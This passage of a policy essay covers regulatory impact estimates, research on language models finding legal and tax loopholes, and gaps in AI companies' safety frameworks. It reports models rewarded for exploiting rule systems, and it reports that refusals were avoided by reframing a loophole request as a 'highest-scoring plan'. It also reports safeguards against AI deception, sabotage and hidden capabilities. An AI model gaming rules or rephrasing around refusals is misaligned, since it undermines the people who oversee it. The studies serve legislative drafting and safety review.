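The California Department of Finance (2024) had already reviewed the assessment. In its letter, it generally agreed with the method but pointed out that some percentages implied state revenue of about $2 trillion, several times the real amount. It raised no concerns about the growth rates or avoidance.

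When the regulator narrowed the rules in May 2025, its estimate of the first-year cost fell to $1.2 billion. Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) attributes much of the fall to the narrower definition of automated decision-making, which covers far fewer businesses. The National Law Review put the drop in automated-decision costs at 83%. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the projected ten-year cost of the whole package had fallen from $10 billion to $4.8 billion by the time the board adopted the final rules.

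The narrowing looked like a pure saving partly because Behnke and colleagues had found no data for valuing the benefits of the automated-decision rules. If only costs are counted, the best definition is one that covers nobody. The estimate also can't separate firms that the regulator meant to leave out from firms that escape by giving a manager nominal power to overrule the software. There are no compliance records to check any of this against yet, because firms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

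### Changing the AI Act without a full assessment

When the European Commission proposed its digital omnibus in November 2025, it published its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) instead of a full impact assessment. It had consulted the public and a panel of small businesses, and run "reality checks" in which companies described their experience with the Act.

The published figures are mostly savings. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promised that the whole package would cut administrative costs by up to €5 billion by 2029. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from lighter AI Act duties for smaller companies. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 assessment, which estimated the total cost of compliance for high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million. The two figures may cover different things, since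 the earlier one left out quality management, but a full assessment would have had to explain the gap.

The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and warned that several of the package's amendments could create loopholes. Savings estimates don't account for loopholes, so a firm that used one would simply appear to have saved more. I-Com (2026), an Italian research institute, reported the view that the omnibus needed a full assessment given its effects on business and fundamental rights. The Commission is also planning a "fitness check" of how the EU's digital laws work together, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as the second step, after the omnibus.

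### Are the numbers just guesses?

A sceptic could fairly object that all of this is guesswork. The Commission had little evidence for its estimate of 5% to 15%, and an official who wants a rule can choose figures that favour it. Precision can also make a bad estimate look authoritative. California stated its estimate of $105.2 billion to the nearest hundred million, but by its critics' arithmetic it was more than eleven times too high.

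But leaving avoidance out is also a guess, because it assumes there will be none. That assumption is hard to defend in the worked example, where any firm that can restructure for €5,000 saves €15,000.

Ranges and break-even points require less certainty. If one official expects 10% of firms to escape and another expects 60%, both can support the rule, because it is worth €22.5 million at 10% and €5 million at 60%. They need to resolve their disagreement only if the escape rate might exceed 74%, or if the firms most likely to escape are also the most dangerous.

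Circular A-4 recommends a similar test for benefits that nobody can price, which is to work out how small they could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. On the Commission's figures, a hiring system might cost €7,000 to bring into line with the AI Act and up to €8,000 a year for an employer to oversee, or up to €47,000 over five years. If a wrongful rejection costs an applicant €5,000, compliance has to prevent ten in those five years to cover the full €47,000. A recruiter could sensibly judge whether it would, without putting a price on fundamental rights.

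The test is less useful for rare disasters. A rule that costs €100 million a year and might prevent a €1 trillion catastrophe pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk by one in 10,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so legislators would probably rely on their existing beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

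## Using AI models to find weak wording

Officials can't estimate how many firms will use a loophole until somebody finds it. AI models can help with the search because, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) notes, they can go through more text than a team of people could.

Finding some faults takes little more than patient reading. When Estonia's parliament changed its gambling tax in December 2025, the clause for 2026 applied the new 5.5% rate only to "skill games". It omitted "games of chance", which the clauses for later years included, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*. Online casinos would have paid nothing. Parliament corrected the law in February 2026, with about €4 million at risk, according to SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026). *From Slip-Up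 to Solution* describes how a former chief information officer of the Estonian government then built a tool in one day that scans legislation for mistakes.

A model that compared the clause for 2026 with the one for 2027 should have detected the missing words. Most loopholes are harder to find because the wording may be exactly what the drafters intended.

### Rewarding a model for getting round the rules

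*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked to. The test used SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real rules, on subjects such as drug patents and insider trading, whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. The researchers removed the fixes to see whether a model would rediscover the loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes planted in realistic institutions, and the last 20 retell those in fictional worlds.

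One model, the planner, reads the rules and a scoring scheme, such as one point for every dollar a traveller saves on a flight. The experiment then runs in rounds:

1. The planner writes six plans for scoring as many points as possible.
2. A second model, the simulator, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list and works out the score. The planner can't see the list.
3. The system turns each successful loophole into a new rule that forbids it.
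4. Training makes the planner more likely to write high-scoring plans, and it tries again under the longer rules.

Ten rounds produce 60 plans per rule system. Liu and colleagues compared this method with three others that use the same number of plans but no training. The table shows the share of known fixes for which each method found at least one matching loophole.

| Method | Real rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
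|---|---|---|---|
| Training for reward | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 separate attempts | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated attempts, with the new rules added each round | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and rewriting the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Most drafting offices could not easily train a model, but any could ask one the same question 60 times. On the real rules, this method recovered almost 90% as many fixes as training did. It also did better than adding a new rule after each success and asking again.

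The match counts may be too high. In the airline simulation, one paragraph-long plan matched nine of the ten historical fixes. It included real tricks, such as booking a flight with a connection and getting off halfway because the longer ticket is cheaper. But it also recommended comparing fuel surcharges, which most people would consider ordinary shopping around. The model that served as the simulator also classified the matches. It agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled cases (a kappa of 0.86), but some of its errors counted plans that merely obeyed the fix as matches.

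When Liu and colleagues asked the planner whether its own plans were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It did better when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, and worse when the plan relied on a vague procedure or on how two institutions interacted.

The automatic fixes were also weak. In five longer runs of 100 rounds, the planner kept finding loopholes after dozens of new rules, and many later plans repeated the old trick in more compliant language. Under the invented licensing law, a similar fix would forbid lenders to call live lending "research". A lender could then call it a "pilot", because the fix bans only one word and still lets lenders choose their own label. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but had a limited effect on how many the planner eventually found, probably because a plan that breaks no rule often incurs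 no penalty.

### Discovery or memory?

The real rules in SocioHack are an imperfect test of whether a model can find loopholes, because it may have seen them in training. Liu and colleagues collected the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, which are the kinds of text that models are trained on. A model that suggests getting off at a layover, for example, may be repeating advice from a travel forum.

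The fictional rules partly test whether the planner relies on memory, since no forum discusses how to get around the rules of an invented magical academy. The planner still found about half of those loopholes, so it can't have relied entirely on remembering specific cases. However, the planted loopholes follow ten patterns from the academic literature, such as clustering just under a threshold, which a model could have learned. Training also lost its advantage on the fictional rules, where 60 separate attempts did better by more than eight percentage points.

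In the drug-patent simulation, the planner's early finds matched reforms from 2003 and 2013, in the right order, and its later ones matched proposals that Congress has not passed. Memory could explain the later matches too, since the proposals were public, although Liu and colleagues present those matches as evidence of novelty.

A cleaner test would use laws whose loopholes became known only after the model's training data ended. The main danger for a drafter is trusting the model too much. A model that is good at finding famous old loopholes may be worse at finding those in a new bill, because nobody has yet written about them.

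Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their simulator simplifies how institutions work, and the historical fixes cover only loopholes that regulators noticed. They trained only open-weight models, which anyone can download, not the leading commercial ones. Four other open models recovered 46% to 52% of the real fixes. The researchers regard the results as evidence that rewards can lead a model to loopholes, not as a measure of how much real-world damage this would do.

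### Planting faults on purpose

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested models on flaws that lawyers had created, so the right answers were known. In computing, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. The paper uses the term for an undiscovered flaw in the law that can cause serious disruption as soon as somebody notices it, without a court case. Its main example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members turned out to hold a second citizenship, often without knowing it, and the resulting crisis lasted about 18 months.

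To make each puzzle, a lawyer chose a familiar statute, found a clause that much of it depended on, and changed the clause in a way that looked harmless. This took three to ten hours. In one puzzle, the lawyer slightly narrowed some technical definitions. The new definitions still sounded like plain English, but they made conduct legal that the statute should have banned.

The models received the original and altered texts and had to explain what had gone wrong. The best of the six, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10% of the puzzles, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The worst, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 1.85%.

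The task was easier than reviewing a new bill because it included a correct version for comparison. But it was also harder, because each puzzle had only one accepted answer and a model got no credit for finding a different real flaw. Sadler and Sherburn believe lawyers would do much better, but they report no scores for lawyers.

These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a drafter could expect in late 2026. A drafting office can still use the method by planting ten faults in a copy of its own bill and counting how many a current model finds. If the model finds only three, its failure to find other faults in the bill is little evidence that there are none.

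### Lessons from tax

Tax law is a good place to test loophole-finding because the savings are measurable. For *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles translated selected company and tax laws into code by hand. Their program then tried many ways for a multinational to arrange its subsidiaries and license its patents.

Every complete arrangement earned the same revenue before tax: $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Profits after tax should therefore have been roughly equal. But when the researchers sorted the arrangements by profit, they found that profits rose in sharp steps, which suggested that some groups of arrangements used a loophole. The most profitable group used two Dutch provisions about three times per arrangement, while no other group averaged more than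 0.6.

The program had rediscovered the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich". In this scheme, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the rest of the group. The scheme was already notorious, and the researchers had chosen which laws to encode, so the result demonstrated the method but did not reveal a new loophole. Language models were also unreliable at turning legal text into code, which is the main obstacle to using the method on a whole statute.

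A drafter can apply the same idea without code by checking whether two arrangements with the same practical effect have the same legal result, as they usually should. New York City's hiring rule fails this test because an employer that weights a software score at 40% needs an audit, while one that weights the same score at 33% may not need one.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 American tax schemes, mostly from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of abusive transactions. Reconstructing each scheme took an expert at least nine hours. For each one, the models received the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and were asked to devise a scheme. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

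One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer holds the largest share of a trust fund that makes two opposite bets, so one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet first, and most of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share. When the fund later closes the winning bet, most of the gain goes to the other investors. Congress had restricted such paired bets, but the scheme avoids the restrictions because the fund closes both in the same tax year.

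Models were much less reliable as judges of these schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme could not work, then asked newer models whether the broken version was "viable", meaning it had at least a reasonable legal basis. An expert would have rejected all 36, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20.

When asked that stricter question, none of the three models called a broken scheme "correct". This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until none of them did. The models' grades for newly written schemes also matched the expert's poorly, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.48.

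### Finding where a rule becomes unclear

In *PENUMBRA*, Rhodes (2026) looks for the point at which a rule stops giving a clear answer, whereas loophole searches look for a way around the rule. Rhodes names the method after Hart's penumbra. Rhodes wrote rules for an AI financial adviser, such as "do not selectively omit material information", and selected 60 to test. Two models acted as evaluators, each with a checklist for every rule.

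The search starts with a response on which both evaluators agree. Another model changes a few words, and the evaluators judge the new version. If their verdict stays the same, the model may make a larger change. The search stops when the verdict changes, for example when both evaluators had found a violation and now only one does. It saves the last version before the verdict changed and the first version after.

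In one pair of responses, the AI adviser had found that a company depended heavily on a few customers. The first mentioned the company's high valuation and cyclical demand, and the second added "customer concentration issues". The evaluators called the first a violation and accepted the second.

Rhodes's search found 144 such pairs, covering 47 of the 60 rules, with a median of 14 words changed. In 78 pairs, the evaluators agreed that one version violated the rule and the other didn't. In the other 66, they disagreed about one of the two versions. When Rhodes instead asked a model to write one compliant and one violating response, the two differed by a median of 378 words, so comparing them reveals little about where the line between compliance and violation is.

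These pairs resemble mock cases that differ in a single fact, and a drafter could adapt the method to produce such cases. For the licensing law, a model could start with a recruiter who reads CVs in alphabetical order and change one detail at a time until the evaluators decide that the software "substantially assists".

Rhodes also tested two ways to recognise a hard case, using 77 compliant responses at three levels of difficulty.

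| | Clear | Heavily hedged | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence an evaluator reported | 0.935 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Share on which two evaluators disagreed | 0% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

Confidence barely changed, so a drafter shouldn't treat "93% confident" as a sign that a clause is clear. Disagreement rose with difficulty, but those percentages represent zero, one and two disagreements. A second set of checklists produced one, three and three. The pattern is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish it.

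### Doubtful rules and faulty checklists

Two evaluators can disagree because the rule is unclear or because the checklist for applying it is badly written. To tell which, Rhodes asked the evaluators to judge the 66 pairs with a split verdict again without the checklist. They still disagreed on 30 pairs, which suggested that the rule was unclear, and agreed on 35, which suggested that the checklist was the problem. One pair went unclassified.

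The second figure is too high, because 37% of the disagreements disappeared when Rhodes repeated the judgments with the checklist still in place. At that rate, about 24 of the 65 classified pairs would have converged by chance, leaving only about 11 that the checklist explains.

For a drafter, a faulty checklist would correspond to bad guidance, and a doubtful rule to bad statutory wording. Guidance is much quicker to rewrite than a statute, so the comparison is worth running. It is also worth repeating with nothing changed, to see how many disagreements disappear on their own.

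No one has checked whether lawyers or financial advisers would also split over these cases. Both evaluators came from the same company, and a separate model rejected 41% of the responses that both had accepted in the 78 clear-cut pairs. Rhodes suggests a panel of human experts as the next step. Until someone runs one, the pairs show where the verdicts of two particular models change, which may not be where a court's would.

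### Rewording a rule until models agree

AI companies also write rules for the models themselves. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether real chatbot responses complied with 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the majority in more than half of the cases.

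All five models tended to read the rules broadly. Without further instructions, a model used as a tester may therefore read more like an overzealous enforcer than a loophole-seeker, so the drafter has to ask explicitly for the narrow reading.

He and colleagues then tried to repair five of the rules. They gave one model 12 ways of reading a rule, based on methods that judges use, and measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the readings finds compliance, the score is

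−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split six to six. Another model suggested new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered the score without changing the meaning much. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" averaged 0.413, while "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" averaged 0.033.

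Rewording a rule to get more agreement on how it applies can change what it requires. One repair replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, satisfies the second version but arguably not the first. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer probably would, since only the original requires action. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended.

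### Firms can use the same tools

A tool that helps drafters find loopholes can also help firms find them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 schemes, partly to avoid helping tax advisers, but gave the full set to researchers at the Internal Revenue Service. Liu and colleagues withheld plans that people could use against rules still in force. The British government's AI Security Institute helped fund the work on legal zero-days.

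AI models' safety training may hinder the people who draft rules more than the firms subject to them. In SocioHack, models often refused a blunt request to "hack this system and find a loophole", but almost never refused to write the highest-scoring plan under the rules, even when that plan used the same kind of loophole. A government reviewer who asks openly for loopholes may therefore get a refusal, while a company that asks for the cheapest compliant structure gets an answer.

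The firm also has an easier task, because it knows its own business well and needs only one loophole that works. The government's advantage is that it can search a bill for loopholes and fix the ones it finds before any firm has seen the text. It loses that advantage if it searches only after the bill is public, or publishes the findings before repairing the clauses.

### A procedure for testing one clause

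These experiments suggest a way to divide the work between models and people. It requires no special training, only ordinary access to several models.

1. **Plant some faults.** A lawyer makes a copy of the draft, changes a few clauses so that they fail, and keeps a list of the changes. The share that the models find gives a rough idea of how much else they are missing.
2. **Have one model argue for the firm.** Describe the firm's business and the cost of complying, and ask for the cheapest plan that breaks no rule. Make about 60 separate attempts, and require every plan to quote the words it relies on.
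3. **Have another model argue for the enforcer.** Ask it for harmless conduct that the words could cover, again with quotations. The experiments on loopholes did not measure this skill, so planted examples of overreach are especially useful here.
4. **Let each side answer the other.** Remove duplicates, then ask the firm's model to reply to the enforcer's arguments and the enforcer's model to reply to the firm's. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), in its review of earlier research, describes a model that predicted court decisions accurately after reading arguments for both parties.
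5. **Use other models as judges.** Choose at least two from different companies, because models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes. Ask each question several times and swap the order of the arguments. Some models in the studies that *Silicon Formalism* reviews gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions when researchers repeated them exactly. SocioHack's planner, asked which of two plans would score higher, was right 66% of the time when the better plan came first and 41.5% when it came second.
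6. **Give the results to a lawyer.** The lawyer should read every argument that any judge accepted, a sample of those that all of them rejected, and every case on which they split. A split may reveal an unclear phrase even if neither side's argument would win.

Suppose the two advocates produce 30 different arguments about the licensing law, and 6 of them are sound. If a judge accepts all 6, and accepts unsound arguments as often as the models in the tax study accepted broken schemes, it will also accept 8 to 13 of the 24 unsound ones. The lawyer then has 14 to 19 arguments to read instead of 30, and more than half of those will be unsound.

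The lawyer also has to check each plan against material the models did not have. A plan may quote the clause correctly and still fail because of a court decision, another statute or a definition 40 pages away. For the lender that calls its live loans "research", the lawyer would look up how courts have read similar exemptions, then decide whether the clause needs a new definition or the model's argument is well written but wrong.

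## Testing AI companies' usage policies and safety frameworks

Lawyers can check an argument about a statute against court decisions, but AI companies' own rules have almost no case law. The company that wrote the rules also interprets and enforces them, and can amend them, so a tester has to examine the company's procedures as closely as the rules' wording.

Testers should expect a developer to read its safety framework narrowly, because the framework restrains the developer itself. They should expect it to read its usage policy broadly, because the policy restrains customers, and blocking one harmless request does the company almost no harm, while allowing a dangerous one could end in disaster. A powerful customer may nevertheless push for a narrower reading of the usage policy.

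### Five questions for a safety framework

A tester can ask the same questions about every threshold in a framework:

1. Who decides that a model has met it?
2. On what evidence?
3. By when?
4. What has to happen next?
5. Can the company change the text first?

The table applies them to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

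| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |
| **On what evidence?** | Analysis and argument, with no fixed tests | Capability tests and expert judgment | "Early warning" tests, then a closer assessment |
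| **By when?** | In a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some riskier models | Before release for "High" capability, and during development for "Critical" | Before general release, and before some large internal uses |
| **What follows?** | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations. | Safeguards must be in place before release (High) or further development (Critical). | A review of the argument that the risk is acceptable, and possibly a pause |
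| **Can the text change first?** | Yes, if the board approves | Yes. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. | Yes |

None of the three companies needs an outsider's agreement before it decides that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI has the firmest answer to the fourth question. Anthropic's answer used to be similar. The first version of its policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

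Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones might set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

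Karnofsky is right about the old text, and the main weakness of any self-imposed rule is that the developer can amend it instead of looking for a loophole. The newer version is more candid, since a promise to pause that the company would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false comfort. But the newer version also leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

A tester can mark the verbs in a policy to see how firmly it commits the company. Anthropic says it "will publish" a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders can check whether it does. They can't check whether it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them. The company describes those goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

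### OpenAI's "High" model and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and chose that category as a precaution.

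Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special protections, which are designed to stop an AI from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, found no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before the release, and alleged that it had left them out. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

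OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Fortune reported that, under this clarification, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

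OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because protections against an AI that acts on its own matter less if it can't do so for long. The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI published the clarification together with the model, when it had already decided to release the model and had a strong incentive to prefer the reading that allowed the release.

The clarification also replaced one unclear phrase with another, "long-range autonomy". Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one can work alone for two hours and the other for two days. A panel would need to know which of them has long-range autonomy and how OpenAI would measure it. OpenAI also assumed, without being able to prove it, that its model had a high hacking ability, but it didn't make the same cautious assumption about autonomy, the other half of the test.

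The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria for Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. He asked whether the company disputed this, and whether it would have the matching safeguards in place before continuing. The Midas Project's founder also thought that a plain reading of the criteria put the models at that level. Both critics were judging from outside, and OpenAI knows far more about its models. But a finding of Critical could stop development, so OpenAI also has more to lose from that finding than from any other.

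A tester can avoid this conflict of interest by running the mock cases early, when no real release depends on the answers. A panel would classify invented models with various combinations of hacking ability and autonomy, and the company would publish the results. The company could later depart from those results, but it would have to explain why.

### What counts as doubling the pace of research?

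Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is much more detailed, and the company has still had to rewrite it twice. The policy treats the threshold as met in either of two situations. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
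- The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, not from more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the "effective" scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

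This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' output. Suppose AI lets researchers achieve two years of gains in efficiency in one year, while computing power grows as usual. The total is 3 × 9 = 27 times. Since progress compounds, the right comparison is between logarithms:

log 27 / log 9 = 1.5

Progress is only 1.5 times as fast as normal. To reach 81 without extra computing power, the researchers would have to improve efficiency 27-fold in a year, three times their usual pace.

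Version 3.0 did not make this clear. It referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that people could read this as doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April it specified progress. Readers outside the company had pointed out the ambiguity, so a few weeks of public reading served as an adversarial review.

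The July rewrite dealt with a different mock case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. The company admits the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July version narrowed the threshold and took effect on the 8th, a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. The change probably made little difference to that report, because the new wording excludes only a constant or slowing pace of progress, and the dispute that followed was about how much progress had accelerated. A reader might still find it suspicious that Anthropic narrowed the threshold just before it had to report on it, but Anthropic published its reason and a marked-up copy of the changes.

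### METR's review and Anthropic's announcement

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. METR, the independent evaluator, had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a better description.

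METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's threshold, but did not conclude that they had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

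The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR also estimated the pace in October, using an index that combines many capability tests, and found that scores were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

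Two honest people can reach different answers from numbers like these. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could defend almost any reading.

By contrast, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on anything it had seen current models do. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

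Where Anthropic made the announcement may be significant, because American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. Its lawyers therefore had a strong reason to get this passage right, and they revised it twice in about two weeks. In the filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met.

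### Are expectations a good trigger?

The words "or expect" allow the threshold to be met before a benchmark shows that progress has doubled. By then, the research behind the doubling is finished, and precautions come too late. METR raised a related concern earlier in 2026 in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

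The same words make the decision harder to check. An outsider can compare an observed trend with test results, but has to trust the company about a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rivals go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't say which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

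A developer could therefore misuse an expectation clause by always forecasting slightly less than a doubling, to stay under the threshold, or by announcing that it had met the threshold, to impress investors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did the second, and its detailed warnings seem poorly suited to that purpose. But a tester should still ask what record the company keeps of its forecast, so that someone can later compare it with what happened.

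It is also unclear what actions the announcement triggers. The policy's plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for security threats from staff or AI systems, and researching much stronger security. The threshold itself sets no deadline for finishing this work. In its filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

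Anthropic has to get an outside review of a risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if the company concludes that "it crosses the threshold" for automated research. The word "it" refers to a single model, but the second route to the threshold concerns the pace of progress across models rather than any one model's abilities.

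The two differed in November. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, states that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. A loophole-seeker could argue that the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, so the duty to seek a review hasn't begun. Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain competitive situations depend on the same definition.

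There are good replies to this argument. Another part of the policy lists outside review among the plans for this threshold without mentioning a particular model, although a footnote says the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review in any case. Anthropic has also given METR wide access, which suggests that it isn't using the definition to avoid scrutiny. But the gap is still in the text, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

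### Does California's SB 53 reward vague promises?

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must cover certain topics, such as how the developer sets thresholds and reduces risks, but the developer decides how strict to be.

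Before SB 53 took effect, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. The law was in force by the time of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so The Midas Project could allege a breach of it. That allegation does not establish a breach, and The Midas Project could not sue, because only the Attorney General can enforce these duties.

The law does favour vague promises, as a missed deadline at Anthropic helps to show. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. If a developer with the same deadline in its SB 53 framework missed it by three days today, an overzealous Attorney General could treat that as a violation. A rival that had promised only to test its models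 "regularly" would be safe even if it finished three months after that deadline.

A company's lawyers will notice this and suggest replacing "within three months" with "regularly". But a framework that says almost nothing might fail to cover the required topics, and a company that boasts about a vague promise could mislead the public about what it does. The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer under the law's heaviest duties. A developer that values its reputation might reasonably accept the risk and keep specific deadlines in its framework.

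Companies can also keep their ambitions and their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a footnote leaves SB 53's definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". This lets the company promise more in its policy than it could safely promise in a compliance framework. But readers may wrongly assume that the state can enforce the policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still apply to it, since the ban also covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

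SB 53 only partly addresses the problem of developers changing their frameworks before they act. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a threshold on the 1st of the month, release a model on the 10th and tell the public on the 30th. Anthropic has a stricter rule for itself, promising to publish each new version of its framework by the day that version takes effect.

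### "All lawful purposes"

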